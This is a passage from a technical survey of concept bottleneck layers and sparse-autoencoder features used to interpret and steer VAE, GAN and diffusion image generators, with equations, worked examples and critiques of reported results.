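Few experiments compare a built-in layer with a controller on the same kind of generator, using the same data and concepts. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* makes this comparison on a VAE that generates small organic molecules. The controller identified chemical substructures more accurately than the built-in layer on all four concept lists, by 1 to almost 6 percentage points.

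Reading substructures accurately did not guarantee that the controller could steer them well. On the list of ten common substructures, the controller switched one on in 18.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 32.0 per cent for the built-in layer. On lists of 35, the two were about equally good at switching substructures on, and the controller was better at switching them off.

The built-in layer clearly outperformed the controller once the researchers steered towards a whole combination of concepts instead of changing one concept in isolation. They used the nearest combination in the training data that included the desired substructure. With 35 common substructures, the built-in layer succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts and the controller in 9.2 per cent. The controller left 85 per cent of the other concepts unchanged, compared with 49 per cent for the built-in layer, which suggests that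 the controller's bounded search often hardly changed the molecule.

On the list of ten, relaxing the bound ε from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the controller's success at switching on substructures from 13.3 to 18.8 per cent, but reduced the share of other concepts that stayed unchanged from 77.7 to 66.7 per cent. In an image generator with a controller, stronger edits would probably also change more of the other concepts.

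The molecule results are evidence that the controller is not the better steering tool in general, but they do not settle whether it is better for images. The researchers counted every chemically invalid molecule as a failed intervention, and face images have no comparable validity rule. They also did not test a CB-AE, which practices interventions during training. That practice is the part of the post-hoc design most directly aimed at steering.

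## Concept layers in diffusion models

In a GAN or a VAE, the concept layer runs once per image, so a face has one value for "smiling" and a user changes it once. A diffusion model runs its network at every denoising step. Over 50 steps, the layer produces 50 values for "smiling", each from a different noisy version of the image, and an intervention has to replace the value at each step.

The early values contain little information about the face. At noise level t, the network receives

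x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. The noise schedule in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* gives these weights:

| Noise level | Weight of the clean image | Weight of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 900 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

At noise level 900, even a perfectly trained layer could hardly distinguish a smile from a frown. The concept loss is therefore lowest when the layer's predicted probability of a smile equals the share of training faces that smile, which is about half in CelebA. The layer then outputs a nearly even mixture of the "present" and "absent" vectors. If a user sets the probability to 0.9, the rest of the network receives a mixture that it rarely received at this level in training.

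The face may not be settled at that stage. The original DDPM sampler adds fresh noise after each step, so one picture at level 900 can still turn into many different faces. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Görgün, Sammani and colleagues, 2025) examines when during denoising the noise turns into a specific concept. This timing matters for a concept layer because an edit made after that point has to undo something already in the picture.

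### What the skip connections carry around the layer

Ismail and colleagues put the layer after the U-Net's middle block, but the second half does not work from the layer's output alone. Each stage of the first half also sends its features straight to the stage of the second half that has the same grid size, through a skip connection. In the notation of Oueslati and colleagues, slightly simplified, the two halves are

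e(x_t) → (h, s) and g(h′, s) → predicted noise

Here h is the activation from the smallest grid, h′ is the concept layer's output when given h, and s stands for all the skip features, which the layer doesn't change.

Suppose a face at noise level 100 already shows a closed, solemn mouth, and a user sets "smiling" to 0.9. The layer's output now represents a smile, but the skip features still contain the closed mouth at a finer resolution. Training does little to resolve this conflict in favour of the layer. The task loss rewards accurate noise prediction, and at low noise levels the model can probably predict noise well from the skip features alone. The concept loss applies only to the layer's probabilities, and the orthogonality loss only to the vectors inside the layer, so neither restricts the skip features.

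The concept values are therefore least informative at high noise levels and easiest to ignore at low ones. This may partly explain why steering on the eight CelebA concepts worked only about half as well in Ismail and colleagues' diffusion model as in their GAN, although the two generators differ in many other ways.

Removing the unsupervised embedding from a diffusion model would be a simple test. If the images stayed good, the skip features would have to be supplying the missing detail. Ismail and colleagues ran this test only on a GAN, and its image quality fell sharply.

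A large model without a concept layer provides some indirect evidence. In *SteeringDiffusion*, Wu and Summa (2026) blended skip features from an image in a reference style into the generation of another image. This shifted the style by 0.022 on their measure, almost as much as the 0.025 from their own steering method. It changed the picture's structure far more than their method did, by 0.40 against 0.14 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference between two images. The skip features in that model, at least, contain enough to change both style and structure.

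The picture itself is another route around the layer. Each denoising step computes

x_{t−1} = a · x_t − b · (predicted noise) + fresh noise

where the schedule sets the constants a and b. The concept layer can influence only the predicted noise. Everything already visible in x_t goes on to the next step without passing through it, and this would be true even of a U-Net with no skip connections.

The middle of the U-Net, called the bottleneck, can still be a useful place to steer. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) steers both there and in the encoding of the prompt. At the bottleneck, the method optimises a vector on images that contain the desired combination of concepts, then adds the same vector to the output throughout sampling. A concept layer instead recomputes its "present" and "absent" vectors at every step, so the edit can adapt as the picture becomes clearer.

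### Using the layer only below noise level 400

Kulkarni and colleagues train the CB-AE, their autoencoder for frozen generators, only on noise levels from 0 to 400, because above that the images are too noisy for it to predict the concepts. During image generation, the CB-AE is active only below 400, and the original network runs alone at higher noise levels.

The 50 evenly spaced steps are 20 levels apart, so about the first 30 run without the CB-AE, and the user has no concept values to read or change during them. The CB-AE runs in the remaining 20 or so. By the time the first values appear, the picture has a weight of 0.44 under the standard schedule, and much of its composition is probably in place. The frozen second half of the U-Net still needs the skip features it was trained with, so these presumably bypass the CB-AE during the remaining steps.

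Kulkarni and colleagues describe a generator with a CB-AE as inherently interpretable. This is fair for everything after the cut in a GAN, since the whole latent passes through the concept vector. The description is too broad for the diffusion model, where a user can read and edit named concepts during the last 20 steps, but those concepts do not explain how the earlier steps formed the image.

Late edits can still change more than fine detail. Among the five CelebA concepts for which Kulkarni and colleagues give separate results, the CB-AE on a DDPM succeeded most often with "male", in 39.6 per cent of attempts, compared with only 15.7 per cent for "high cheekbones". However, the images were only 64×64 pixels, and the classifier may have responded to makeup or hair rather than the shape of the face.

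The readings agreed with a separate classifier 85.0 per cent of the time on CelebA and 89.8 per cent on CelebA-HQ. Kulkarni and colleagues do not break these figures down by noise level, so the figures don't show whether the readings at level 380 are nearly as good as those at level 0, or whether 400 is the right place to stop.

Training also differs from the GAN version. Generating images with a DDPM is slow, so Kulkarni and colleagues generated them in advance and added a random amount of noise to one at each training step. The second half of a U-Net outputs predicted noise rather than a finished image, so the labelling model labels the saved clean image. In describing the DDPM training, Kulkarni and colleagues do not specify what replaces the labelling model's check on each edited image.

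Searching for a small change to the latent raised the success rate here too, but Kulkarni and colleagues found that it produced worse images than swapping logits did. They had found the opposite with StyleGAN2. They judged the diffusion images by eye, as they report no FID for the diffusion version.

### Moving the concepts into the latent

*Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation*, a project on the ICLR 2026 conference site, also argues that a bottleneck inside the network suits single-step generators such as GANs better than diffusion models, which work over a sequence of steps. Its method, CBDiffuse, moves the concepts out of the network and into the data that the network denoises.

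CBDiffuse is a latent diffusion model, which compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers, adds and removes noise in that grid, and decodes the result into pixels. Each position in the grid has several numbers, called channels. In CBDiffuse, some or all of these are concept channels, so the model denoises the concepts along with the rest of the picture. Concept masking helps train the model, but the abstract does not explain what is masked or when.

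If x_t consists of concept channels, everything passed from one step to the next is in those channels, and so is the input to the skip connections. This keeps information from bypassing the concept channels, which moving a concept layer within the U-Net could not do. The difficulty would be making each channel represent only its named concept, because the channels would also have to carry any image information that the named concepts leave out.

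According to its abstract, CBDiffuse gives better steering and control than earlier work on CelebA-HQ and CUB. The abstract gives no figures for steering or image quality, and no full paper appears to be public, so the design is promising but not yet shown to solve the problem.

### Editing photographs with a concept module

Oueslati and colleagues keep the concept layer inside the U-Net. Their method, C-VCE, edits photographs to reverse a classifier's decision, for example from "not smiling" to "smiling". It compresses the photograph with an encoder from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and denoises the result with a U-Net trained on CelebA. A concept module replaces the U-Net's bottleneck, but the skip features still go directly to the U-Net's second half.

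C-VCE trains that second half differently from the design of Ismail and colleagues. While the U-Net learns to predict noise, the module uses the photograph's true labels instead of its own predictions. The second half therefore receives definite values such as 0 and 1 at every noise level, the same values an intervention supplies. A separate loss trains the module to predict the labels.

At each step of an edit, the network runs twice, once with the target concepts and once with the module's own reading. C-VCE combines the two predictions:

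(1 + w) · (prediction with target) − w · (prediction with own reading)

The main experiments use w = 3. If the two predictions for one number are 0.30 and 0.20, the result is 4 · 0.30 − 3 · 0.20 = 0.60, so the concept's effect grows from 0.10 to 0.40. Both runs use the same skip features and the same noisy image, so the difference comes only from the concept module. This technique, known as classifier-free guidance, gives the concepts more influence relative to the information that bypasses the module.

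To keep the edit small, C-VCE starts from the photograph with noise added up to level 200, rather than from pure noise. It also uses a classifier's gradient to compute a mask of the regions that matter most to the decision. Outside the mask, a second term pulls the picture back towards the original. Oueslati and colleagues present the method as needing no separate noise-robust classifier. They still use an external classifier for the mask, but they apply it to an estimate of the clean image.

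They compared C-VCE on CelebA with L-DVCE, which steers a latent diffusion model with gradients from a classifier:

| Measure | C-VCE | L-DVCE |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that reversed the decision | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Average change per value (l₁) | 0.0156 | 0.0227 |
| Identity preserved | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Face detector failed | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| sFID, a local version of FID (lower is better) | 11.42 | 11.65 |

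C-VCE changed the photographs less and ruined fewer faces, while L-DVCE reversed slightly more decisions and preserved identity slightly better. The difference in sFID is small. The table compares two complete systems, so it does not isolate the effect of the concept module. The mask alone could be much of the reason C-VCE changed the photographs less, since it keeps most of the picture close to the original.

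The success rate of 97.9 per cent is also not comparable with the far lower steerability of the DDPMs above, because C-VCE started from a photograph, amplified the concept's effect and used a classifier to locate the edit. The result still suggests that a concept module in the U-Net can have a strong effect despite the skip connections, at least with that help.

Ismail and colleagues embedded a concept bottleneck in the U-Net itself in 2024. Oueslati and colleagues believe their method, C-VCE, is the first to do this, although their paper's background section describes that kind of model. Their claim is more plausible for counterfactual explanations than for diffusion models in general.

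### Steering without a full bottleneck

A diffusion model can also take concepts as an input, without a layer that predicts them. In *Exploiting Interpretable Capabilities with Concept-Enhanced Diffusion and Prototype Networks*, Carballo-Castro, Laguna and colleagues (2024) give the network a learned vector for each concept. They average the vectors of the concepts a user has chosen and add the result to the vector that encodes the current noise level, which the network already uses at every step.

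Carballo-Castro and colleagues tried three ways to represent an absent concept: leaving out its vector, reversing the vector's sign, and learning a second vector for absence. The first is limited because the network receives the same input for "no black wings" as for no instruction about wings. They nevertheless saw no remarkable difference between the three.

The evidence for the diffusion model consists of example pictures of birds from CUB and mammals from Animals with Attributes 2, with no measure of image quality or control. In these pictures, birds with black wings look better than birds with yellow wings. Black wings occur in 41.4 per cent of the training images and yellow wings in 6.4 per cent, so the model probably had too few examples of yellow wings. Carballo-Castro and colleagues contrast their method with restrictive bottlenecks and stress that users can ask for a concept to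 be absent. Users can also ask for this with the concept layer of Ismail and colleagues.

Wu and Summa go in another direction with SteeringDiffusion. They leave a text-to-image model frozen and train a small network to turn the prompt into a short code, v. At the middle and later blocks of the U-Net, this code sets an adjustment to the normalised activations h:

adjustment = s · f(t) · (γ(v) · h + β(v))

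The functions γ and β turn the code into a scale and a shift for each layer. The user controls only the overall strength, s, and at s = 0 the model is unchanged. The factor f(t) suppresses the adjustment at early steps and strengthens it near the end, because Wu and Summa consider texture and appearance easiest to change then. Kulkarni and colleagues also restrict their method to the later steps, but their reason is that early concept readings are unreliable.

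Wu and Summa trained the method on paintings from ArtBench and tested how smoothly it moves a picture towards a style. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, raising s steadily strengthened the style and reduced the similarity to the unsteered picture, with no reversals in any of the four styles. They also compared SteeringDiffusion with LoRA, a common way to adapt a model through small changes to its weights. At about equal similarity to the unsteered picture and with about as many trainable parameters, SteeringDiffusion shifted the style 33 to 80 per cent further.

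The code v makes control easier but does not explain the image. It needs no more than about 16 numbers, none of which has a name. The network computes them from the prompt without using the image, so although a user can ask for more Art Nouveau, v does not show whether the image contains any.

### How far these designs have reached

| Design | Diffusion model | Images | Predicts named concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
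| Ismail and colleagues | DDPM trained with the layer | Faces, birds, digits, web images | Yes |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Frozen DDPM | Faces, birds | Below level 400 |
| *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* | Latent diffusion model | Faces, birds | In its latent |
| Oueslati and colleagues | Latent U-Net trained with the module | Faces | Yes |
| Carballo-Castro and colleagues | Model with concepts as input | Birds, mammals | No |
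| Wu and Summa | Frozen Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL | Paintings | No |

Only SteeringDiffusion has measured results on large text-to-image models. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 860 million weights, and SDXL is larger and generates images at 1024×1024 pixels. Wu and Summa tested two styles on SDXL and again found that increasing the strength made the style more pronounced. But the strongest setting also made images match their prompts less well for ukiyo-e, a Japanese print style.

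The closest a labelled layer has come to contemporary settings is the 155-concept model that Ismail and colleagues trained on web images. They show pictures in which the artistic style changes while the objects stay the same, and conclude that the approach can scale to such settings. They report no steerability or FID scores for this model, so the conclusion rests on selected examples. They also used SDXL in a separate experiment on empty cups, but the concept layer was in their own, smaller model.

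Newer text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net with a transformer, which treats the picture as a list of patches and keeps the same number of patches from block to block. There is no smallest grid in the middle, so the position after the middle block is not a natural bottleneck. But if the transformer has no long skip connections, a developer could place a concept layer between two blocks and send everything the later blocks receive about the picture through it. The noisy picture would still pass from step to step outside the layer. None of the experiments in the table used a transformer-based text-to-image model, so it is still unknown whether a labelled layer can steer one without damaging its images.

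## Features found in a generator's activations and named afterwards

Developers of a concept layer choose the concepts first and then train the layer to represent them. Interpretability researchers often work in the reverse order. They split a frozen generator's activations into thousands of recurring patterns, called features, without using labels, and then try to name each one. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to list, but it may not find a particular concept, such as "smiling".

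### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The activation at one position in a U-Net may have 1,280 numbers, but a text-to-image model can draw far more than 1,280 kinds of thing. Researchers explain this with the superposition hypothesis, according to which each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, these directions overlap, and only a few concepts are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the directions. It expands an activation into a much longer list of numbers and sets nearly all of them to zero, whereas the CB-AE of Kulkarni and colleagues compresses a latent into a short list.

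Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion v1.4. For an activation x, theirs computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation x and uses the weights W_enc to compute one value per feature. ReLU turns negative values into 0, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to 0. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value, sums the results and adds b back. Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂.

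Suppose x = (2, 2), b = 0 and k = 1, and four features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions as weights, the four values are 2, 2, 2.8 and −0.4. ReLU turns the last into 0, and TopK keeps only the 2.8. The decoder outputs

2.8·(0.8, 0.6) = (2.24, 1.68)

and the loss is 0.24² + 0.32² = 0.16.

Older sparse autoencoders use a loss that penalizes the sum of the feature values instead of a TopK step. According to *Revelio* (2024), which applies sparse autoencoders to several diffusion models, this penalty makes training difficult, and keeping exactly k features avoids the problem. Some features may still never become active, so Tinaz and colleagues add a smaller loss that trains long-inactive features to reproduce whatever the active ones missed.

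### Replacing an activation or adding to it

If the reconstruction replaces the activation, the rest of the generator receives (2.24, 1.68) instead of (2, 2), even if no one has made an edit. As with a CB-AE, this reconstruction error can lower image quality.

Adding a feature's direction to the original activation avoids this loss. To double the third feature in the example, a user adds 2.8·(0.8, 0.6) to (2, 2) and gets (4.24, 3.68). Doubling the feature and decoding it would give (4.48, 3.36), which omits the part of the activation that no active feature represents, (−0.24, 0.32). As with the concept controller, unedited images are identical to the original generator's output. But these images do not depend on the features, which may describe only part of what the generator uses.

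In Stable Diffusion, sparse autoencoders left much of the variance in the activations unexplained. Tinaz and colleagues gave each autoencoder 5,120 features and kept 10 or 20 active at each position. The reconstructions explained 50 to 63 per cent of the variance in the prompted activations in the middle block of the U-Net, and 36 to 78 per cent across all the blocks and settings they tried. They judged decoding the features unsuitable for edits, and instead added feature directions to the original activations.

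Their formula for removing an object only approximates switching off the object's features. It subtracts a fixed amount of each feature's direction, whereas setting a feature to zero would mean subtracting exactly the amount present.

### What the features represent at each denoising stage

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate sparse autoencoders for the start, middle and end of denoising, using activations from 200,000 prompts. Training one for the middle block took about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

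To name the features, the researchers generated images from another 40,000 prompts and used ready-made vision models to identify and outline the objects. A feature received an object's name if its active area overlapped the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area two shapes share divided by the area they cover together. Each named feature therefore has a list of objects rather than a definition. This method works better for objects such as dogs than for moods or styles, so they also looked through example images to choose features for "cartoon" and "painting". Some features could not be named at all. They were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed, perhaps because the sparse autoencoder had to activate a fixed number of features, k.

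The features contain information about a picture's layout from the first denoising step. Tinaz and colleagues used the middle block's activations at that step to predict where the objects named in the prompt would end up, with an average IoU of about 0.26. That is a rough match, but the model's own estimate of the finished picture still shows nothing recognisable at this point. The predictions had nearly stopped improving by the middle of denoising.

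Stable Diffusion has more information at the first step than an unprompted DDPM, because it receives a prompt describing the image. Tinaz and colleagues also used DDIM, a sampling method that normally adds no fresh noise after the start, unlike the original DDPM sampler. The prompt and the initial noise together therefore determine the image.

To test whether the features affect the image, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine each of ten objects, such as a bee or a book, to one quarter of the picture. They also added the directions for "cartoon", "sea and sand" and "painting" across the whole picture, using 1,000 prompts. In the table, CLIP similarity estimates how well a picture matches the concept, and LPIPS again measures visible change.

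| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edits counted as successes | Average rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Layout edits worked well only in the early stage, given that objects land in the chosen quarter of the image 25 per cent of the time by chance. Style edits worked best in the middle stage. In the early stage they rearranged the scene without giving it the style, and in the final stage they changed only small details of texture.

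The success rates for style overstate how well the edits worked, because any rise in CLIP similarity counted as a success, however small. Edits in the final stage succeeded 78 per cent of the time by this measure, although Tinaz and colleagues describe them as ineffective. The average rise in similarity is more informative, and it was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the other two.

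These results matter for deciding when a concept layer should run. If a DDPM settles its composition as early as Stable Diffusion does, Kulkarni and colleagues' CB-AE runs too late to move anything in the picture, because it runs only below noise level 400. Wu and Summa made their style adjustment strongest near the end, the stage that was least effective for Tinaz and colleagues, but the two methods differ too much for this to be a direct contradiction.

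Layout edits in the early stage also needed ten times the strength setting used in the middle stage. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that information bypasses the edit through the U-Net's skip connections and through classifier-free guidance, which runs the network a second time without the prompt. They did not apply the edit to that second run. They expect diffusion transformers to solve the skip-connection problem.

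### CASL and the Editing Precision Ratio

A user who only wants to control "smiling" would have to search thousands of roughly named features for it. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, start from the concept instead and find the features that produce it. They train a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck of a frozen diffusion model, where each position has 512 numbers, and expand these into 65,536 features. They then freeze the encoder and train a linear map from the feature values z to a shift in the activation:

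Δh = W z + b

The training uses 1,000 real images per concept, without individual labels. A CLIP-based loss rewards shifts that change the picture in the way the text changes from "face" to "smiling face", and a second term keeps the new picture close to the old one. The features with the largest weights in the map are then treated as the smiling features. To edit a face, the method takes only the strongest of these, multiplies its contribution by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activation. The sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error therefore does not affect the image.

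A single feature predicted its concept poorly. He and colleagues trained a simple classifier on it and measured accuracy on balanced test sets, where guessing gives 50 per cent. For "smiling", accuracy was 67 per cent with one feature and 99 per cent with sixteen. With sixteen features it was 82 per cent for "big nose" and 86 per cent for "young", although the paper's text gives more than 93 per cent for every concept. Edits, however, became less precise with each additional feature. A developer who follows this method would therefore have to use many features to detect a concept but only one to edit it.

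He and colleagues measure precision with a new metric, the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR):

EPR = average change in the target concept's score / average change in the other concepts' scores

The scores are the logits of a classifier trained on the CelebA attributes. If an edit moves the logit for "smiling" by 3.0 on average and the logits for the other attributes by 0.7, the EPR is about 4.3. The EPR therefore accounts for side effects, which plain steerability ignores.

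The formula uses absolute changes, however, so an edit that removes a smile instead of adding one would score just as well. Being a ratio, it also doesn't show whether the edit was strong enough to see. And it depends heavily on the classifier. In the main results, which cover 32 images per attribute, CASL had the highest EPR on all five face attributes, using a classifier called ResNet18. He and colleagues repeated the measurement with three others. For "smiling", the three highest-scoring methods compared as follows:

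| Classifier | CASL | SwiftEdit | Asyrp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4.47 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.24 | 4.52 | 3.49 |
| VGG16 | 3.63 | 4.68 | 3.74 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.37 | 2.43 | 2.37 |

CASL leads only when ResNet18 is the classifier. With VGG16, photographs that the model had regenerated without any edit scored slightly higher on EPR for "big nose" than CASL's edits did (0.907 against 0.902). He et al. acknowledge that the metric is sensitive and advise comparing methods only under the same classifier. But the methods' ranking also changes with the classifier, so even that comparison is unreliable.

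Three of the baselines, including SwiftEdit and Concept Sliders, ran on different generators from CASL. Asyrp is a closer match because it also learns a shift at the bottleneck with a CLIP loss, but without sparse features. CASL changed the picture less than Asyrp on all five attributes (for "smiling", LPIPS was 0.243 against 0.358) and preserved the person's identity better. On four of the five, it matched the target description no better than Asyrp. The sparse features may have made CASL's edits more precise, or the edits may have been weaker, because He and colleagues chose the strength for each concept by eye.

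The main text describes a single shift during sampling, while the appendix describes a shift at each of about 50 steps, so anyone repeating the experiment also has to choose between the two procedures.

### Pruning features and adding missing concepts

CASL can only align a concept with features that the sparse autoencoder has already found. The experiments in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* suggest that many of the concepts people want have no such feature. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on CLIP's image encoder, using photographs from ImageNet. They named each feature with CLIP-Dissect, which compares how strongly the feature responds to many images with how well each word on a list fits those images.

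The features covered 96 per cent of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, 73 and 55 per cent of two longer lists of concepts related to ImageNet, and only 28 per cent of a list of 20,000 common English words. Each feature receives only its best-matching name, so some concepts may be missing because a near-synonym matched the feature better. Still, some concepts had no feature even though there were far more features than concepts.

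Features that people can read also did not necessarily steer an image. The researchers tested this on UnCLIP, a version of Stable Diffusion that takes a CLIP-encoded image as input instead of a prompt. Only 12 per cent of the features scored above average on both readability and steering. According to their figures, 45 per cent of the more readable features were above average at steering, compared with 58 per cent of the less readable ones.

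To address this, CB-SAE scores every feature on both counts, deletes the weakest and keeps about 30,000. It adds a small concept bottleneck alongside the remaining features, with one unit for each wanted concept they lack. CLIP supplies the pseudo-labels. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding the contributions of the retained features and the five most active named concepts.

On UnCLIP, CB-SAE increased the two readability scores by an average of 34 per cent but the two steering scores by an average of only 2 per cent (from 0.642 to 0.659 and from 0.654 to 0.664). The 14.5 per cent steering gain in the paper's abstract is an average that includes text-generating models. Part of the improvement comes from deleting the lowest-scoring features, which raises the average of those that remain. In one of the text models, the researchers scored the added concepts and the retained features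 separately, and the added concepts were easier to read but slightly worse at steering.

The steering test for images measures how closely a steered picture resembles the photographs that activate the feature most. It does not measure image quality, which was judged by eye. Steering ordinary features often produced noisy pictures, while steering the added concepts produced cleaner ones. The test itself may cause some of the noise, because one version sets a single feature to a high value and all others to zero, a combination no real photograph would produce.

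Results from one model may not carry over to another. Two versions of CB-SAE shared 1,329 concepts, and how well each concept steered UnCLIP was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how well it steered a model that answers questions about images. CB-SAE also works on the encoding of the input image, before denoising begins, so its values describe what the generator is asked to produce, as a prompt does, rather than the finished picture.

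### Replacing a layer for good

In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) permanently replace one of the generator's layers with sparse features. Their method, BLOCK, uses a transcoder, which learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input and can therefore take the layer's place. A sparse autoencoder instead learns to reproduce its own input.

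Kumar and colleagues chose the layer that connects the text encoder to the network that generates the image, because the prompt must pass through it in all the models they studied. These were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Flux with 12 billion parameters, and two sizes of Infinity, which builds an image piece by piece at increasing resolution instead of denoising it. Training needs only prompts and the original layer's outputs, so it never runs the large image network. To remove a concept such as "Van Gogh", the method finds the features that become active on those words and redirects them.

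In this design, the reconstruction error does reach the generator on every use, whatever the prompt. Kumar and colleagues report that the method nevertheless preserves image quality and still works when users remove several concepts one after another, which degraded images with earlier weight edits. Their most prominent result, an advantage of up to 21 percentage points over other methods on Flux, measures how reliably the model stops drawing unwanted styles, not the quality of the remaining images.

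The layer's position probably helps. The layer carries the prompt rather than the picture, so a small error changes the instructions slightly but leaves the network that draws the details intact. The result is encouraging for sparse layers on the text side of a large model. A sparse layer in the middle of the denoising network would have to reproduce the developing picture, and the reconstructions by Tinaz and colleagues were far from complete there.

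Kumar and colleagues also describe the change as impossible to remove, because the original layer is gone. This is true for someone who has only the modified model, but anyone with a copy of the original weights could put the old layer back.

### Describing activations in natural language

A list of features, like a list of concepts, limits what a user can ask. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer free-form questions about a picture that is still being generated. Their Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO) takes activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer, and uses a small network to condense them into 64 vectors. It then inserts these vectors into the language model, Llama 3.1, as if they were part of the question.

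The training set has about 2.5 million questions and answers on 500,000 generated images. Some questions are about things the prompt mentions, and others are about details the generator added, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was only "capital letter a".

Yamamoto and colleagues trained separate versions of DAO for steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step process. At all three steps, DAO answered more accurately than a larger vision-language model that looked at the unfinished picture, and the gap was especially wide at step 6. Accuracy was low when DAO received no activations or those of a different image, so its answers depended on the picture in progress. At later steps, accuracy improved little on questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint, but much more on questions about texture, clothing, hair and colour. This agrees with Tinaz and colleagues' findings in an older U-Net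 model. DAO's accuracy, like a probe's, does not show that the generator uses the information.

DAO can also help to steer. Yamamoto and colleagues train a small adjustment to the generator's weights so that DAO becomes more likely to give the desired answer about the picture. They compared this with Concept Sliders and with the same kind of training based on the vision-language model. Stronger edits usually succeed more often but also change more of the picture, so a comparison at arbitrary strengths can mislead, as with CASL. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore set a limit on DreamSim, a measure of visible difference from the unsteered images. For each method and attribute, they used the most successful strength within the limit. The success rates are averages over eight attributes:

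| DreamSim limit | DAO | Concept Sliders | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40.6% | 16.8% | 16.4% |
| 0.4 | 67.6% | 56.6% | 27.3% |
| 0.5 | 81.2% | 75.8% | 31.2% |

DAO's advantage over Concept Sliders was 24 percentage points under the strictest DreamSim limit but only 5 under the loosest, so it matters most to someone who wants to keep the rest of the picture unchanged. However, DreamSim does not distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, and a picture can stay within the limit and still look worse.

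The steering also differs from an intervention on a concept layer because DAO guides the training of the weight adjustment, and the adjusted generator then runs without DAO.

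## What the named concepts explain and what passes around them

A concept layer may assign "smiling" a value of 0.9, and the generated face may smile, even though the value did not cause the smile. The later layers could have used other information in the concept layer's output, or information that bypassed the layer, such as through a diffusion model's skip connections. The value explains the smile only if it is correct and the image depends on it. Researchers have mostly tested whether the values are correct, which is easier than testing whether the image depends on them.

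### What the unsupervised embedding contributes

When Ismail and colleagues removed the unsupervised embedding from a GAN, so that only the named concepts reached the generator, the FID rose to 44.1. They give no FID for the intact GAN, but their StyleGAN2, diffusion model and VAE, all with concept layers, scored between 8.2 and 9.3 on CelebA. This GAN evidently needs the unnamed information in the unsupervised embedding to produce good images.

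Steerability also fell, from 25.6 to 16.5 per cent. This is surprising, because an embedding that duplicates the named concepts weakens interventions, so removing it should strengthen them. Without the embedding, the vectors for "smiling" and the other concepts probably had to encode hair, pose and background as well, so editing one concept disturbed all of these. The damaged images may also have made the classifier used to evaluate the interventions less accurate.

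Kulkarni and colleagues examined the unsupervised embedding of a CB-AE on StyleGAN2. They generated 5,000 faces and, for each of the embedding's 40 numbers, collected the ten faces with the highest values. One set of ten had sunglasses in common and another had earrings, neither of which was a named concept. This is an easy way to find candidates for the next list of concepts, but it explains the embedding less well, because the ten faces show only what images share when a number is at its highest. The researchers also do not report changing the number to see whether the sunglasses disappear.

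Unlabelled units in classifiers have not corresponded neatly to individual concepts either. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, added such units to a concept bottleneck, which reduced its error on bird species from 19.9 to 17.7 per cent. In a second network, for driving scenes, heat maps showed a single unlabelled unit responding to a traffic sign, the signals and the cars in front. When Sawada and Nakamura replaced some of the named bird concepts with unlabelled units, the network remained accurate, but the new units did not represent the missing concepts.

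### How named concepts leak

A concept's predicted value can also carry information beyond the concept itself. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed this by training x-ray classifiers with only one concept in the bottleneck. A model that received only the true value of the tenth concept had a typical error of 0.80 arthritis grades. When a model instead predicted that concept from the x-ray, with its concept predictor and grade predictor trained jointly, the error was 0.44, nearly as low as the 0.42 achieved with all ten concepts. The network had apparently used the spare precision of a single number to encode information about the grade.

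When Margeloiu and colleagues trained the two halves separately, most of this advantage disappeared and the error was 0.75 or 0.79, depending on the procedure, so they recommend separate training. A generator with an unsupervised embedding cannot fully follow this advice, because the embedding has no labels and can learn only from the rest of the training.

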